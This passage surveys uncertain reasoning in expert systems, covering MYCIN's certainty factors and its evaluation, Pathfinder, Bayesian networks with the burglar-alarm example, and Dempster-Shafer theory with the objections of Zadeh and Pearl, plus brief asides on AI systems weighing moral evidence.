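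William Clancey doubted that anyone could give a fact a weight independent of its whole context. Two weak findings might together convince Yu that a patient had a fungal infection, while two others with the same certainty factors might not. Some combinations might make no sense. A doctor who saw six such findings together might stop adding them up and ask why the patient had been given corticosteroids. Clancey suspected that Yu had broken single arguments into pieces too small to mean anything separately, and he wanted each rule to state a complete observation.

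Yu replied that he had separated the findings because he believed they were independent, and because separating them covered subtle clinical situations that the program would otherwise miss. Within days, Clancey softened his position, deciding that a rule with a tiny CF might be more likely than other rules to be independent, since its author had evidently seen no stronger use for the finding combined with other findings. He still insisted that somebody had to check whether such rules were independent.

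Jan Aikins, also on the project, objected to defining CFs precisely. She wrote that once the team had defined 0.5 and 0.7, it would have to define 0.25, then 0.225, and medicine was not exact enough for that. Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, had told her he expected experts on the East Coast to disagree with whatever CFs Stanford chose. She argued that rigorous definitions would invite such disagreement, and doctors elsewhere might refuse to use the program. Aikins thought a CF should give only a rough, commonsense idea of how valid a rule was, and that the team should spend its time adding medical knowledge.

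Yu thought inviting disagreement was an advantage. The program's advice affected people's lives, so if a doctor on the East Coast had data against a CF, "we had better know about it". Clear criteria would let outsiders criticise the rules and would help a doctor in Boston to add new ones, which Aikins had feared would be difficult. I think Yu had the better argument about honesty, though Aikins was right about the drawbacks.

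Vague numbers would have made the experts' disagreements harder to find, but would not have resolved them. A later experiment supported Aikins on how much precision the program needed.

### Rounding the numbers

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how sensitive MYCIN was to its CFs. They took ten meningitis cases and rounded the CF of every rule to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With two, they were 0.5 and 1. Clancey and Cooper rounded negative CFs the same way and did not change the combination formula. They then compared MYCIN's list of likely organisms and its choice of drugs with the original results.

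| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases, out of 10, where the list of organisms changed | Cases where the drugs changed too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are a subset of those in the column before it. With two intervals, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in only three of those nine.

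The choice of scales probably explains part of the pattern. Experts had used 0.2 and 0.8 especially often, and both values lie exactly on the ten- and five-interval scales, so many rules did not change. With two intervals, rounding to the nearest value turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1, which discards weak evidence and treats strong evidence as proof. Surprisingly, seven patients would still have received the same drugs.

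The MYCIN team gave three reasons for this stability. Chains of reasoning were short, and premises were often certain, so errors had little chance to multiply. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine CFs. And one drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could reach a different conclusion about the organism and still recommend the same treatment. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the details of their CFs, and that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength.

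A program without these features may be much less stable. Ng and Abramson (1990), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, added random noise to Pathfinder's conditional probabilities and ran 60 cases with known diagnoses. The original program put the right disease first in 98.3% of cases. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduced this to 90.0%, and 0.1 reduced it to 61.0%. Ng and Abramson wrongly described the MYCIN experiment as a comparison with the CFs switched on and off. Clancey and Cooper had only rounded the CFs, and rounding nearly always leaves a strong rule at least as strong as a weak one.

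Other medical networks withstood far more noise. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, tested three networks for liver and bile diseases. Even their lowest level of noise would often move a probability of 80% to below 30% or above 97%, yet the average probability given to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. The kind of noise probably explains part of the contrast with Pathfinder. Ng and Abramson added it directly to the probabilities, and adding 0.005 to a probability of one in a million makes it about 5,000 times larger. Henrion and colleagues added it to the logarithm of the odds, which avoids such jumps at a given noise level. They also measured an average, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and they warned that predictive programs might be more sensitive than diagnostic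 ones.

So the rounding experiment does not show that rough numbers are good enough in general. An AI system choosing between two nearly tied actions, with no option that works under both moral views, would lack the protection that broad-acting drugs gave MYCIN.

### MYCIN against the physicians

The ten cases came from an evaluation of MYCIN's advice. In the team's two earlier studies of blood infections, experts had approved of about 75% of the program's advice, less than the 90% the team had hoped for. But the experts knew they were judging a computer, and nobody knew how well a human specialist would have scored.

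In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN was given. The researchers added the treatment each patient actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

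| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

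MYCIN scored highest, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best Stanford specialist, and the evaluation covered only ten cases. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists but does not establish that it prescribed better.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a third of the advice was wrong. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, calculated that two evaluators agreed only 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong about the organism.

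The evaluation tested the whole program, and the calculus was only one part of it. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success to its detailed and current medical knowledge, its systematic approach and the judgment of the clinicians behind its rules, but did not mention certainty factors. Clancey and Cooper found that even drastic rounding of the numbers usually left the treatment unchanged on the same cases, which suggests why ratings of treatment could reveal little about the numbers. The evaluation does show that a rough one-number scheme was enough for expert-level advice in this field.

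Heckerman compared inference methods in Pathfinder on both the quality of the decisions they led to and the quality of their probabilities. Judged by the pathologist's utilities, simple Bayes and the method resembling certainty factors led to equally good diagnoses. But when the pathologist rated how well their probabilities matched his own beliefs, simple Bayes averaged 8.52 out of 10 and the other method 7.33, a difference that was only marginally significant in 24 cases. A doctor who wanted only a diagnosis could have used either method, but one who relied on the probabilities for some other decision might have done worse with the second. A third method, loosely inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, led to worse diagnoses too, and the harm to patients was equivalent to an extra 1 in 100 chance of death. Likewise, people's approval of an AI system's moral choices is some evidence that its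 weights are not disastrous, but weak evidence that the credences it reports are sound.

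## Bayesian networks and the treatment of dependent evidence

A Bayesian network lets its builder state which pieces of evidence depend on one another, while the certainty-factor (CF) model assumes they don't. In small examples, stating these dependencies corrects errors that no choice of CFs could avoid. There is less evidence about how much networks improved full-sized expert systems, although the best test favored them.

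### Why uncertain rules are not modular

If we know that two lines are parallel, we can conclude that they never meet, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. Rules like this are modular. In 1988 Judea Pearl separated modularity into two principles. Detachment means that a rule's conclusion does not depend on how we learned its premise, and locality means that it does not depend on any other facts. Heckerman traced the CF model's errors to applying both principles to uncertain rules, which often violate them.

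Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, used jars of jelly beans to show how locality fails. Suppose someone is given one of three jars at random. One holds a white bean and a black bean, another two white beans, and the third two black beans. The person draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. If the first bean is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. But if the first bean was white and the second is black, the jar must be the mixed one, and the same rule should have a certainty factor of 1. Separate rules for each sequence of draws would give the right answers, but they would be awkward to write and hide how simple the problem is.

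Detachment fails in an example from Max Henrion about the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands of people have died. If each report has a CF of 0.6, the CF model combines them into 0.94, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16. But if all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview, there is only one piece of evidence, and the ratio should be no more than 2.5. The CF model still gives 0.94, because a CF doesn't record where the evidence came from.

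These authors wrote about facts, but an AI system could make the same mistake when it gathers evidence about what people want. If a thousand raters followed the same guidelines, the system may learn little more from their agreement than what was in the guidelines.

### The burglar alarm in both schemes

Heckerman adapted his main example from a 1983 paper by Kim and Pearl. Mr. Holmes's neighbor Watson phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson likes practical jokes, so Holmes checks with Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, and she reports the alarm too. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set the alarm off, and hears on the radio that there has been one.

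In the CF version, Watson's call supports the alarm with a CF of 0.5 and Mrs. Gibbons's call supports it with 0.9. The alarm supports a burglary with 0.99. The newscast supports an earthquake with 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with 0.96. After the two calls, the calculation is:

alarm: 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95

burglary: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94

The newscast adds support of 0.9998 × 0.96 = 0.96 for the alarm, so the figures become:

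alarm: 0.95 + 0.96 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.998

burglary: 0.998 × 0.99 = 0.99

News of an earthquake therefore strengthens the case for a burglary, when it should weaken that case by offering another explanation for the alarm.

The network version has arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each phone call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Heckerman gave it these probabilities:

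| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | any | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | any | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary and earthquake | 0.96 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.95 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.2 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.01 |
| Watson's call | alarm / no alarm | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Mrs. Gibbons's call | alarm / no alarm | 0.4 / 0.04 |
| Newscast | earthquake / no earthquake | 0.9 / 0.0002 |

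Both neighbors call with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if the alarm rang, and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 if it did not. Earthquakes are so rare that before the newscast they hardly matter: the alarm rings with probability 0.95 if there is a burglary and about 0.01 if there isn't. The probability of getting both calls is then:

with a burglary: 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.305

without a burglary: 0.01 × 0.32 + 0.99 × 0.016 = 0.019

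The likelihood ratio is about 16, which raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%.

The newscast raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.03% to 57%. Without a burglary, the alarm now rings with probability 0.57 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.01, or about 0.12, instead of 0.01. That makes the two calls much less surprising:

with a burglary: 0.956 × 0.32 + 0.044 × 0.016 = 0.307

without a burglary: 0.119 × 0.32 + 0.881 × 0.016 = 0.052

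The probability that the alarm really rang rises from 17% to 73%. But because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm, the ratio falls to about 5.9 and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.06%.

The CFs themselves were reasonable. Watson's call, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which corresponds to a CF of 0.5 on Heckerman's reading of CFs as likelihood ratios. The CF of 0.94 after the two calls then implies a 0.17% chance of a burglary, almost the same as the network's answer. After the newscast, the CF model implies about 0.8%, which is roughly 14 times too high.

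Pearl distinguished diagnostic inferences, which run from effects to causes, from predictive ones, which run from causes to effects. The phone calls are effects of the alarm, so they should increase belief in the alarm's possible causes. The earthquake is a cause of the alarm, so evidence of it should reduce belief in the other possible cause. The CF model combines both kinds of support into one number for the alarm and then treats them alike.

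A builder might try to fix this by adding the rule "if earthquake, then burglary" with a CF of −0.7. With these numbers, that would lower the CF for a burglary only from 0.99 to 0.96, still above its level before the newscast. The new rule would also apply when Holmes has heard nothing about the alarm, even though an earthquake is then no evidence against a burglary. Heckerman and Horvitz noted that writing a rule for every combination of observations would work, but if Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

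Similar problems could arise when an AI system learns what a person wants. Suppose someone rejects the system's plan, either because they dislike its aim or because they misread the plan. Evidence that they misread it should make the system less confident that they dislike the aim, even though the rejection itself is certain.

### What the arrows and the missing arrows mean

The alarm network has six yes-no variables, so a full joint distribution would need 63 numbers. The network needs only 12, because it breaks the distribution into a product:

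P(earthquake, burglary, alarm, newscast, Watson, Gibbons) = P(earthquake) × P(burglary) × P(alarm | earthquake, burglary) × P(newscast | earthquake) × P(Watson | alarm) × P(Gibbons | alarm)

Each factor gives the probability of one variable for each combination of its direct causes' values. The 12 numbers are enough to compute the probability of any of the 64 combinations, and adding these probabilities makes it possible to answer any question about the probabilities of the six variables.

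The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which represents a claim about the world. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call because Holmes believes a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. Once he knows whether the alarm rang, learning about the burglary would not change the probability that Watson calls. In general, once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. Heckerman and Horvitz called this a weaker, local kind of modularity. A builder can check this independence one variable at a time and add an arrow wherever it fails, whereas the CF formulas impose their assumptions on the whole system.

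The builder does not have to work out the indirect relationships. A burglary and the newscast are independent at first but become dependent once a neighbor calls, and this follows from the arrows without anyone writing a rule for it.

CF rules had to run from evidence to hypothesis, while a network's arrows can point in whichever direction the expert prefers, usually from cause to effect. The alarm example shows why the probabilities of effects given their causes are more stable. The probability of a burglary given the alarm alone is about 0.9%. If burglaries became ten times as common, it would rise to almost 9%, but the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm would still be 95%, so the builder would only have to change the burglary rate.

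A variable with many causes still needs a large table, with 1,024 rows for ten yes-no causes. Builders often avoid this with the noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. The effect is then absent only if every cause fails to produce it. In the alarm table, the alarm stays silent with probability 0.05 after a burglary alone, 0.8 after an earthquake alone, and 0.99 after neither. Under the noisy-OR, it stays silent after both with probability 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.99 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.99 avoids counting the background chance of a false alarm twice. The alarm therefore rings with probability 0.96, as in Heckerman's table. Ten causes would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The noisy-OR is wrong when causes interfere with one another, for instance if the burglar cuts the power to the alarm.

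### Computing with large networks

Adding up every combination is easy for six variables, but the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-no variable. In the early 1980s Pearl developed a method that avoids listing them, as long as no two variables are connected by more than one path. The method passes messages along the arrows in both directions, with likelihoods going from effects to causes and probabilities from causes to effects.

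In the alarm network, the calls send the alarm a combined likelihood ratio of 20, and the earthquake variable sends it the new probability of 57%. The algorithm uses these to compute the message to burglary, the 0.307 and 0.052 above. It excludes from each message anything that came from the variable receiving it, so it doesn't count any evidence twice. Once messages have passed both ways along every arrow, every variable has its correct probability. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network, as long as no variable has too many direct causes.

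Suppose Watson can also feel earthquakes and tends to phone after one. An arrow from earthquake to his call creates a loop, because the earthquake now affects the call both directly and through the alarm. Pearl's method could then pass messages around the loop and count the same evidence repeatedly. One remedy, also Pearl's, is to fix the value of a variable in the loop, run the method once for each possible value, and take a weighted average of the results.

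Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a more general remedy in 1988. Their method links any two variables that directly cause the same effect, then ignores the direction of the arrows. It adds more links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. It then groups variables that are all linked to one another into clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree, and passes messages between them. In the modified alarm network, burglary, earthquake and alarm form one cluster, while earthquake, alarm and Watson's call form another. The messages between these clusters are about earthquake and alarm, the two variables they share.

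The amount of computation depends on the largest cluster. A cluster of 20 yes-no variables needs a table with more than a million entries, so a combinatorial explosion can occur again where a network's variables are most densely connected. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) reported that Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, usually updated its probabilities in under a second but took almost 20 minutes for some features in its largest group of dependent features. Its algorithm used brute force within each group, and the team was considering replacing it with Pearl's method or Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's.

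No inference algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, using the standard logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. He turned each variable into a coin flip and added a final variable that is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero exactly when the logic problem has a solution. An inference method that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve this problem and thousands of others for which nobody knows a fast general method. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later proved that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and many practical networks have few enough loops for exact methods to work well.

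### Tests on Pathfinder

The Pathfinder team returned to probability partly by accident. The researchers switched the program from a scheme based on Dempster-Shafer theory to simple Bayes without telling their expert, Bharat Nathwani. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman's 1988 comparison confirmed that impression but did not test a Bayesian network. In it, simple Bayes beat stand-ins for certainty factors and Dempster-Shafer theory. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* reports that a pathology resident recorded the features of 26 difficult cases, two of which the study later excluded as confusing. Simple Bayes and the CF-like method each gave the reference diagnosis in 17 of the remaining 24 cases, and the Dempster-Shafer method did so in 12. Nathwani rated the Dempster-Shafer method's probabilities 0.03 out of 10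 on average.

The CF-like method tended to spread its probabilities too widely. Suppose three diseases are equally likely, and each of ten findings has a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. If all ten findings appear, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of about 95%. The CF-like method compares each disease with the average of the other two, so the findings count in favor of both the first and the second. After rescaling, it gives them about 57% and 43%. Yet in five cases Nathwani preferred the CF-like method. Heckerman suspected that dependence among some features in those cases made simple Bayes overconfident, and that the CF-like method's wider spread partly compensated for this.

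In his 1991 book, Heckerman tested the network itself. The team had tried to draw the dependencies among all the features at once and failed. He then devised similarity networks, in which the expert considers two similar diseases at a time and draws a small network of the features that distinguish them. Software combines these into one large network. Heckerman also let the expert group diseases that give a feature the same probabilities. The amount of dead tissue, for example, depends mainly on how aggressive a disease is, so the expert could give one set of probabilities for each level of aggressiveness. This grouping cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from almost 75,000 to under 14,000.

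To compare the new version with the simple Bayes version, a pathologist less specialized than Nathwani entered the features of 53 referred cases into both. Nathwani rated the resulting probabilities without knowing which version had produced them. Heckerman also calculated how much more harm each version's diagnoses would do than the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's own probabilities for the same features.

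| | Simple Bayes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Hours to define the structure | 8 | 43 |
| Probabilities supplied by the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to supply them | 35–40 | 39 |
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases matching the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average harm, as an added risk of death | 340 in a million | 16 in a million |

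The difference in ratings was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence for a difference in harm was weaker (p = 0.08), since it came from the few cases in which a program missed the reference diagnosis. Heckerman used the value that Nathwani placed on small risks of death to calculate that the network was worth about $6,000 per patient and would repay the extra work after three cases. That estimate is very rough because it is based on so few errors.

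It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the network's treatment of dependent evidence. Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. The pathologist had entered dependent features in only three of them. In five others, the network helped because it had led Nathwani to answer more specific questions. For instance, he gave the color of certain cells for each disease and cell type, instead of averaging over cell types in his head. Other improvements came from grouping diseases, from splitting one disease into subtypes, and from what Nathwani had learned since building the older version.

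In 1992 Heckerman and colleagues described the network version as at least as accurate as its expert. The 53 cases alone could not establish this, because the expert's probabilities served as the correct answers. Heckerman had avoided using the patients' true diseases because nonspecialists often misread features under the microscope. In a separate study, those misreadings completely hid the difference between the two versions. A hospital might have gained more from better recognition of features than from a better model of how they depend on one another.

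### Simulated comparisons

Simulations can compare schemes with exact probabilities, but a set of rules rarely determines a full joint distribution, so researchers have to fill in the rest. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from the 1985 Los Angeles workshop, Wise and Henrion (2013) used the maximum-entropy distribution, which fits the stated probabilities while adding as little other information as possible. When evidence arrived, they changed the distribution no more than the evidence required.

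Wise and Henrion tried the approach on rules for diagnosing four kinds of nuclear reactor accident. The rules linked 18 propositions: ten observations, four intermediate conclusions and the four accidents. In each of four runs, they assigned a probability of 95% to the observations that pointed to one accident and 5% to the rest. Fuzzy set theory, which was designed for vague terms such as "tall", produced probabilities that were too extreme, and MYCIN's scheme did the same to a lesser degree. In the run they reported in detail, MYCIN's average error on the intermediate conclusions was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a method that assumed independence, but the independence method did worse than MYCIN on the accidents. Wise and Henrion called the results "primarily illustrative", which seems right for a single set of rules.

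In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, first presented in 1986, Wise (2013) went further by testing 36 small sets of one to twelve rules. He varied features such as chain length, the number of conditions per rule, and whether rules shared evidence. For each set, he tried every combination of input values near 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, which gave 16 to 256 trials. A system scored 1 if it agreed perfectly with the maximum-entropy answer, 0 if it did no better than random guessing, and −1 if it did as badly as possible.

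MYCIN's scheme scored as high as 0.998 on one set of rules and as low as 0.517 on another. A method that assumed conditional independence had the best worst-case score, 0.643. Wise also tested a version of MYCIN that fixed one flaw by no longer ignoring rules whose premises had negative certainty factors. That version's lowest score was 0.011, barely better than guessing.

Wise attributed this to a second flaw that had been offsetting the first. MYCIN's "and" rule uses only the smallest CF. If the evidence is mixed, relying on one piece can produce a large change in the wrong direction. The original version often made no change in such cases, which was usually less harmful. Builders who correct one assumption in a scheme like this should therefore retest the whole scheme.

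These simulations used a form of probability as their standard, so they measured how far other schemes departed from probability but could not test whether probability was the right standard. Wise also converted certainty factors (CFs) into probabilities using the 1975 definition, and Heckerman's likelihood-ratio reading would have given different scores. Even so, Wise's results fit the history of MYCIN well. The CF scheme was usually accurate, but its accuracy depended on features of the rules that a builder could easily overlook.

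### Why networks won and what they left unsolved

The theoretical case against certainty factors did not displace them on its own. Adams had published much of it in 1976, when builders still had no practical alternative. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, Shortliffe recalled being bothered that most later work on networks was theoretical. He had thought the 1970s objections to probability would stand until somebody built a substantial working system. Pathfinder persuaded him that practical methods existed.

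Bayesian networks let builders choose their own independence assumptions. Algorithms such as Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's made many of the computations practical, and Heckerman's methods for questioning experts made the numbers more manageable. Software also helped, because by 1992 builders could use general-purpose programs such as Hugin and Ideal instead of writing their own.

Building a network was still hard work. Nathwani spent more than eight hours checking the independence claims in the combined network, because the theory behind similarity networks did not cover probabilities of zero, and Pathfinder had many. He called the process "quite painful". The program was also hard to revise. When someone changed a probability from zero, the expert might have to supply further probabilities for situations that had been impossible, and these were easy to forget. Such an omission explained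 one of the three cases in which the network did markedly worse than simple Bayes.

A more basic problem is that a network covers only the situations its builder had in mind. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) gives the example of an airline deciding whether to repair or replace a smoking engine. The chance that the aircraft will leave on time depends on the type of fault, but also on the time until departure, the spare parts at that airport and the other demands on the mechanics. These are fixed for any one flight, so a model of that flight can leave them out, but a system that advises on every flight has to include them. Wellman and colleagues proposed storing general knowledge in a more flexible language and having a program build a new network for each decision, but someone still has to supply that knowledge. An AI system that used a network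 for moral questions would have the same problem, and it could give no weight to a consideration missing from both the network its builders designed and its general knowledge.

In 2001 Peter Lucas argued that structures resembling certainty factors survive inside Bayesian networks, and the noisy-OR is a clear example. If two causes independently produce an effect with probabilities x and y, and nothing else can produce it, the effect occurs with probability x + y(1 − x), which is also MYCIN's formula for combining two positive certainty factors. But the noisy-OR's numbers are probabilities that a cause produces its effect, while MYCIN's usually measured how strongly evidence supported a hypothesis. A network builder can also restrict the formula to causes that act independently and write out a full probability table everywhere else.

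## Dempster-Shafer theory: ignorance, conflict and its use for norms

Dempster-Shafer theory attaches two numbers to each claim, rather than the one used by certainty factors and Bayesian networks, because it lets part of a person's belief stay uncommitted. By the early 1980s, some of MYCIN's builders saw the theory as a possible replacement for certainty factors. More recently, researchers have applied it to moral questions, once to learn what a community permits and once to combine the verdicts of several moral theories.

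### Mass, belief and plausibility

In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Gordon and Shortliffe explained the theory with the example of a patient whose jaundice has one of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. Shafer called such a list, on which exactly one answer is true, a frame of discernment.

Each piece of evidence divides a total of 1 among sets of answers, and each set's share is its mass. Suppose a finding supports a problem inside the liver to degree 0.6 but does not favor either hepatitis or cirrhosis, which both fit. The set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} then receives a mass of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the whole frame, because the finding gives no guidance on how to divide it. In probability theory, that 0.4 would have to go to the gallstone and the cancer.

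Two measures follow from the masses:

belief in A = the total mass of all sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = the total mass of all sets that overlap A = 1 − belief in "not A"

Belief is the support the evidence gives A, and plausibility is the support A would have if all the uncommitted mass favored it. In the example, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. Hepatitis alone has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while a gallstone has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

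The gap between belief and plausibility distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. If a doctor knows nothing about the cause, all the mass stays on the whole frame, and each cause has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If good statistics show that the four causes are equally common, each has a mass of 0.25, so its belief and plausibility are both 0.25. A doctor who had to give a single probability might say 25% in both cases. Shafer rejected reading the pair of numbers as an imprecise credence, a range within which some true probability lies, though it looks like one.

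### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying each mass from the first by each mass from the second. Each product goes to the set of answers that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common, and the total of their products, K, measures the conflict. The rule discards K and normalizes the remaining masses, dividing each by 1 − K so that they again sum to 1.

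Suppose a second finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. The theory has no negative numbers, so the finding gives 0.7 to {cirrhosis, gallstone, cancer} and 0.3 to the whole frame. Cirrhosis is the only answer that this set shares with {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, so it receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Nothing conflicts yet. A third finding then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, which contradicts two of the sets:

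K = 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.56

The rule discards more than half of the total and divides the rest by 0.44.

| Set | Mass after two findings | Mass after three |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 | 0.55 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Cirrhosis, gallstone or cancer | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Whole frame | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Hepatitis ends with a belief of 0.55 and a plausibility of 0.68.

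When two findings support the same single answer, Dempster's rule gives the same result as MYCIN's formula, so 0.4 and 0.7 combine to 0.82 under both. The two schemes differ when evidence conflicts. If one finding supports a hypothesis at 0.8 and another opposes it at 0.8, MYCIN returns 0, as if there were no evidence. Dempster's rule assigns 0.44 to the hypothesis and 0.44 to its negation, and leaves 0.11 uncommitted. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred Dempster's result because a doctor with two strong but contrary findings is in a different position from one with none.

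Gordon and Shortliffe recommended Dempster-Shafer theory mainly because medical evidence often points to a group of diseases. A stain may show that an organism belongs to a large family of bacteria without showing which member it is. MYCIN's rule writers had to spread such evidence over a list of organisms, using certainty factors that Gordon and Shortliffe admitted came more from guesswork than from data. With belief functions, an expert could assign the support to the family without dividing it among the members. Doctors often choose treatment at that level. Nobody had yet built the theory into MYCIN, so Gordon and Shortliffe were arguing for a trial of it.

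### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. One gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumor, and the other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumor becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

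Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that Zadeh's model was at fault, not the rule. The first doctor's masses rule out concussion, and the second doctor's rule out meningitis. If both doctors are infallible, the patient must have a tumor. Bayes' theorem would give the same answer if we multiplied the doctors' figures as likelihoods, because each of the other diseases gets a zero from one of the doctors.

Doctors make mistakes, and the theory can represent this by discounting. If a source is 90% reliable, we multiply all its masses by 0.9 and give the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame. The first doctor then gives 0.891 to meningitis, 0.009 to the tumor and 0.1 to the frame. Meningitis now keeps some mass after the combination, because the second doctor might be wrong.

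| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Combined | Combined after a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Brain tumor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Uncommitted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which adapts the case to statistical software, gives much the same result, with about 49.5% for each of the two leading diseases and 1% for the tumor.

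Haenni's defense is sound, but the example still exposes a practical danger. A 1% discount would lower the belief in a tumor from certainty to about 1.5%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the user remembered to leave some doubt. A source that leaves no doubt can also overrule any number of others. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticizes this "dictatorial power" and recommends a different rule. Although discounting repairs the answer, it does not make the disagreement visible. K is still 0.81 after the discount, but the last column of the table does not show that the rule discarded four-fifths of the total.

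### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl saw a more basic problem than conflict between sources. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he argued that belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it, which can be very different from the probability that it is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, but the belief function gives the probability that the evidence rules out every explanation except a fault in that component.

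In his example of the harm this can do, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, with heads for ham and tails for turkey, and Mary will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul reasons that his chance of winning is 50% whichever sandwich it is, so it is 50% overall. But his belief that he will win, in the theory's technical sense, is 0, because neither heads nor tails would prove Peter right while the sandwich is unknown. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief rises to 0.5, because heads would then prove Peter right. It also rises to 0.5 if he learns that the sandwich is turkey, because tails would then prove Peter right.

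If Paul values bets by his belief in winning, he would sell his chance of the $1,000 for a few dollars, ask what is in the sandwich, and then, whatever the answer, pay almost $500 to buy the chance back. Pearl concluded that belief functions could not directly guide rational decisions because they violate what he called the sandwich principle. This principle says that if a claim would deserve one degree of belief given some fact and another given its opposite, its present degree should lie between the two.

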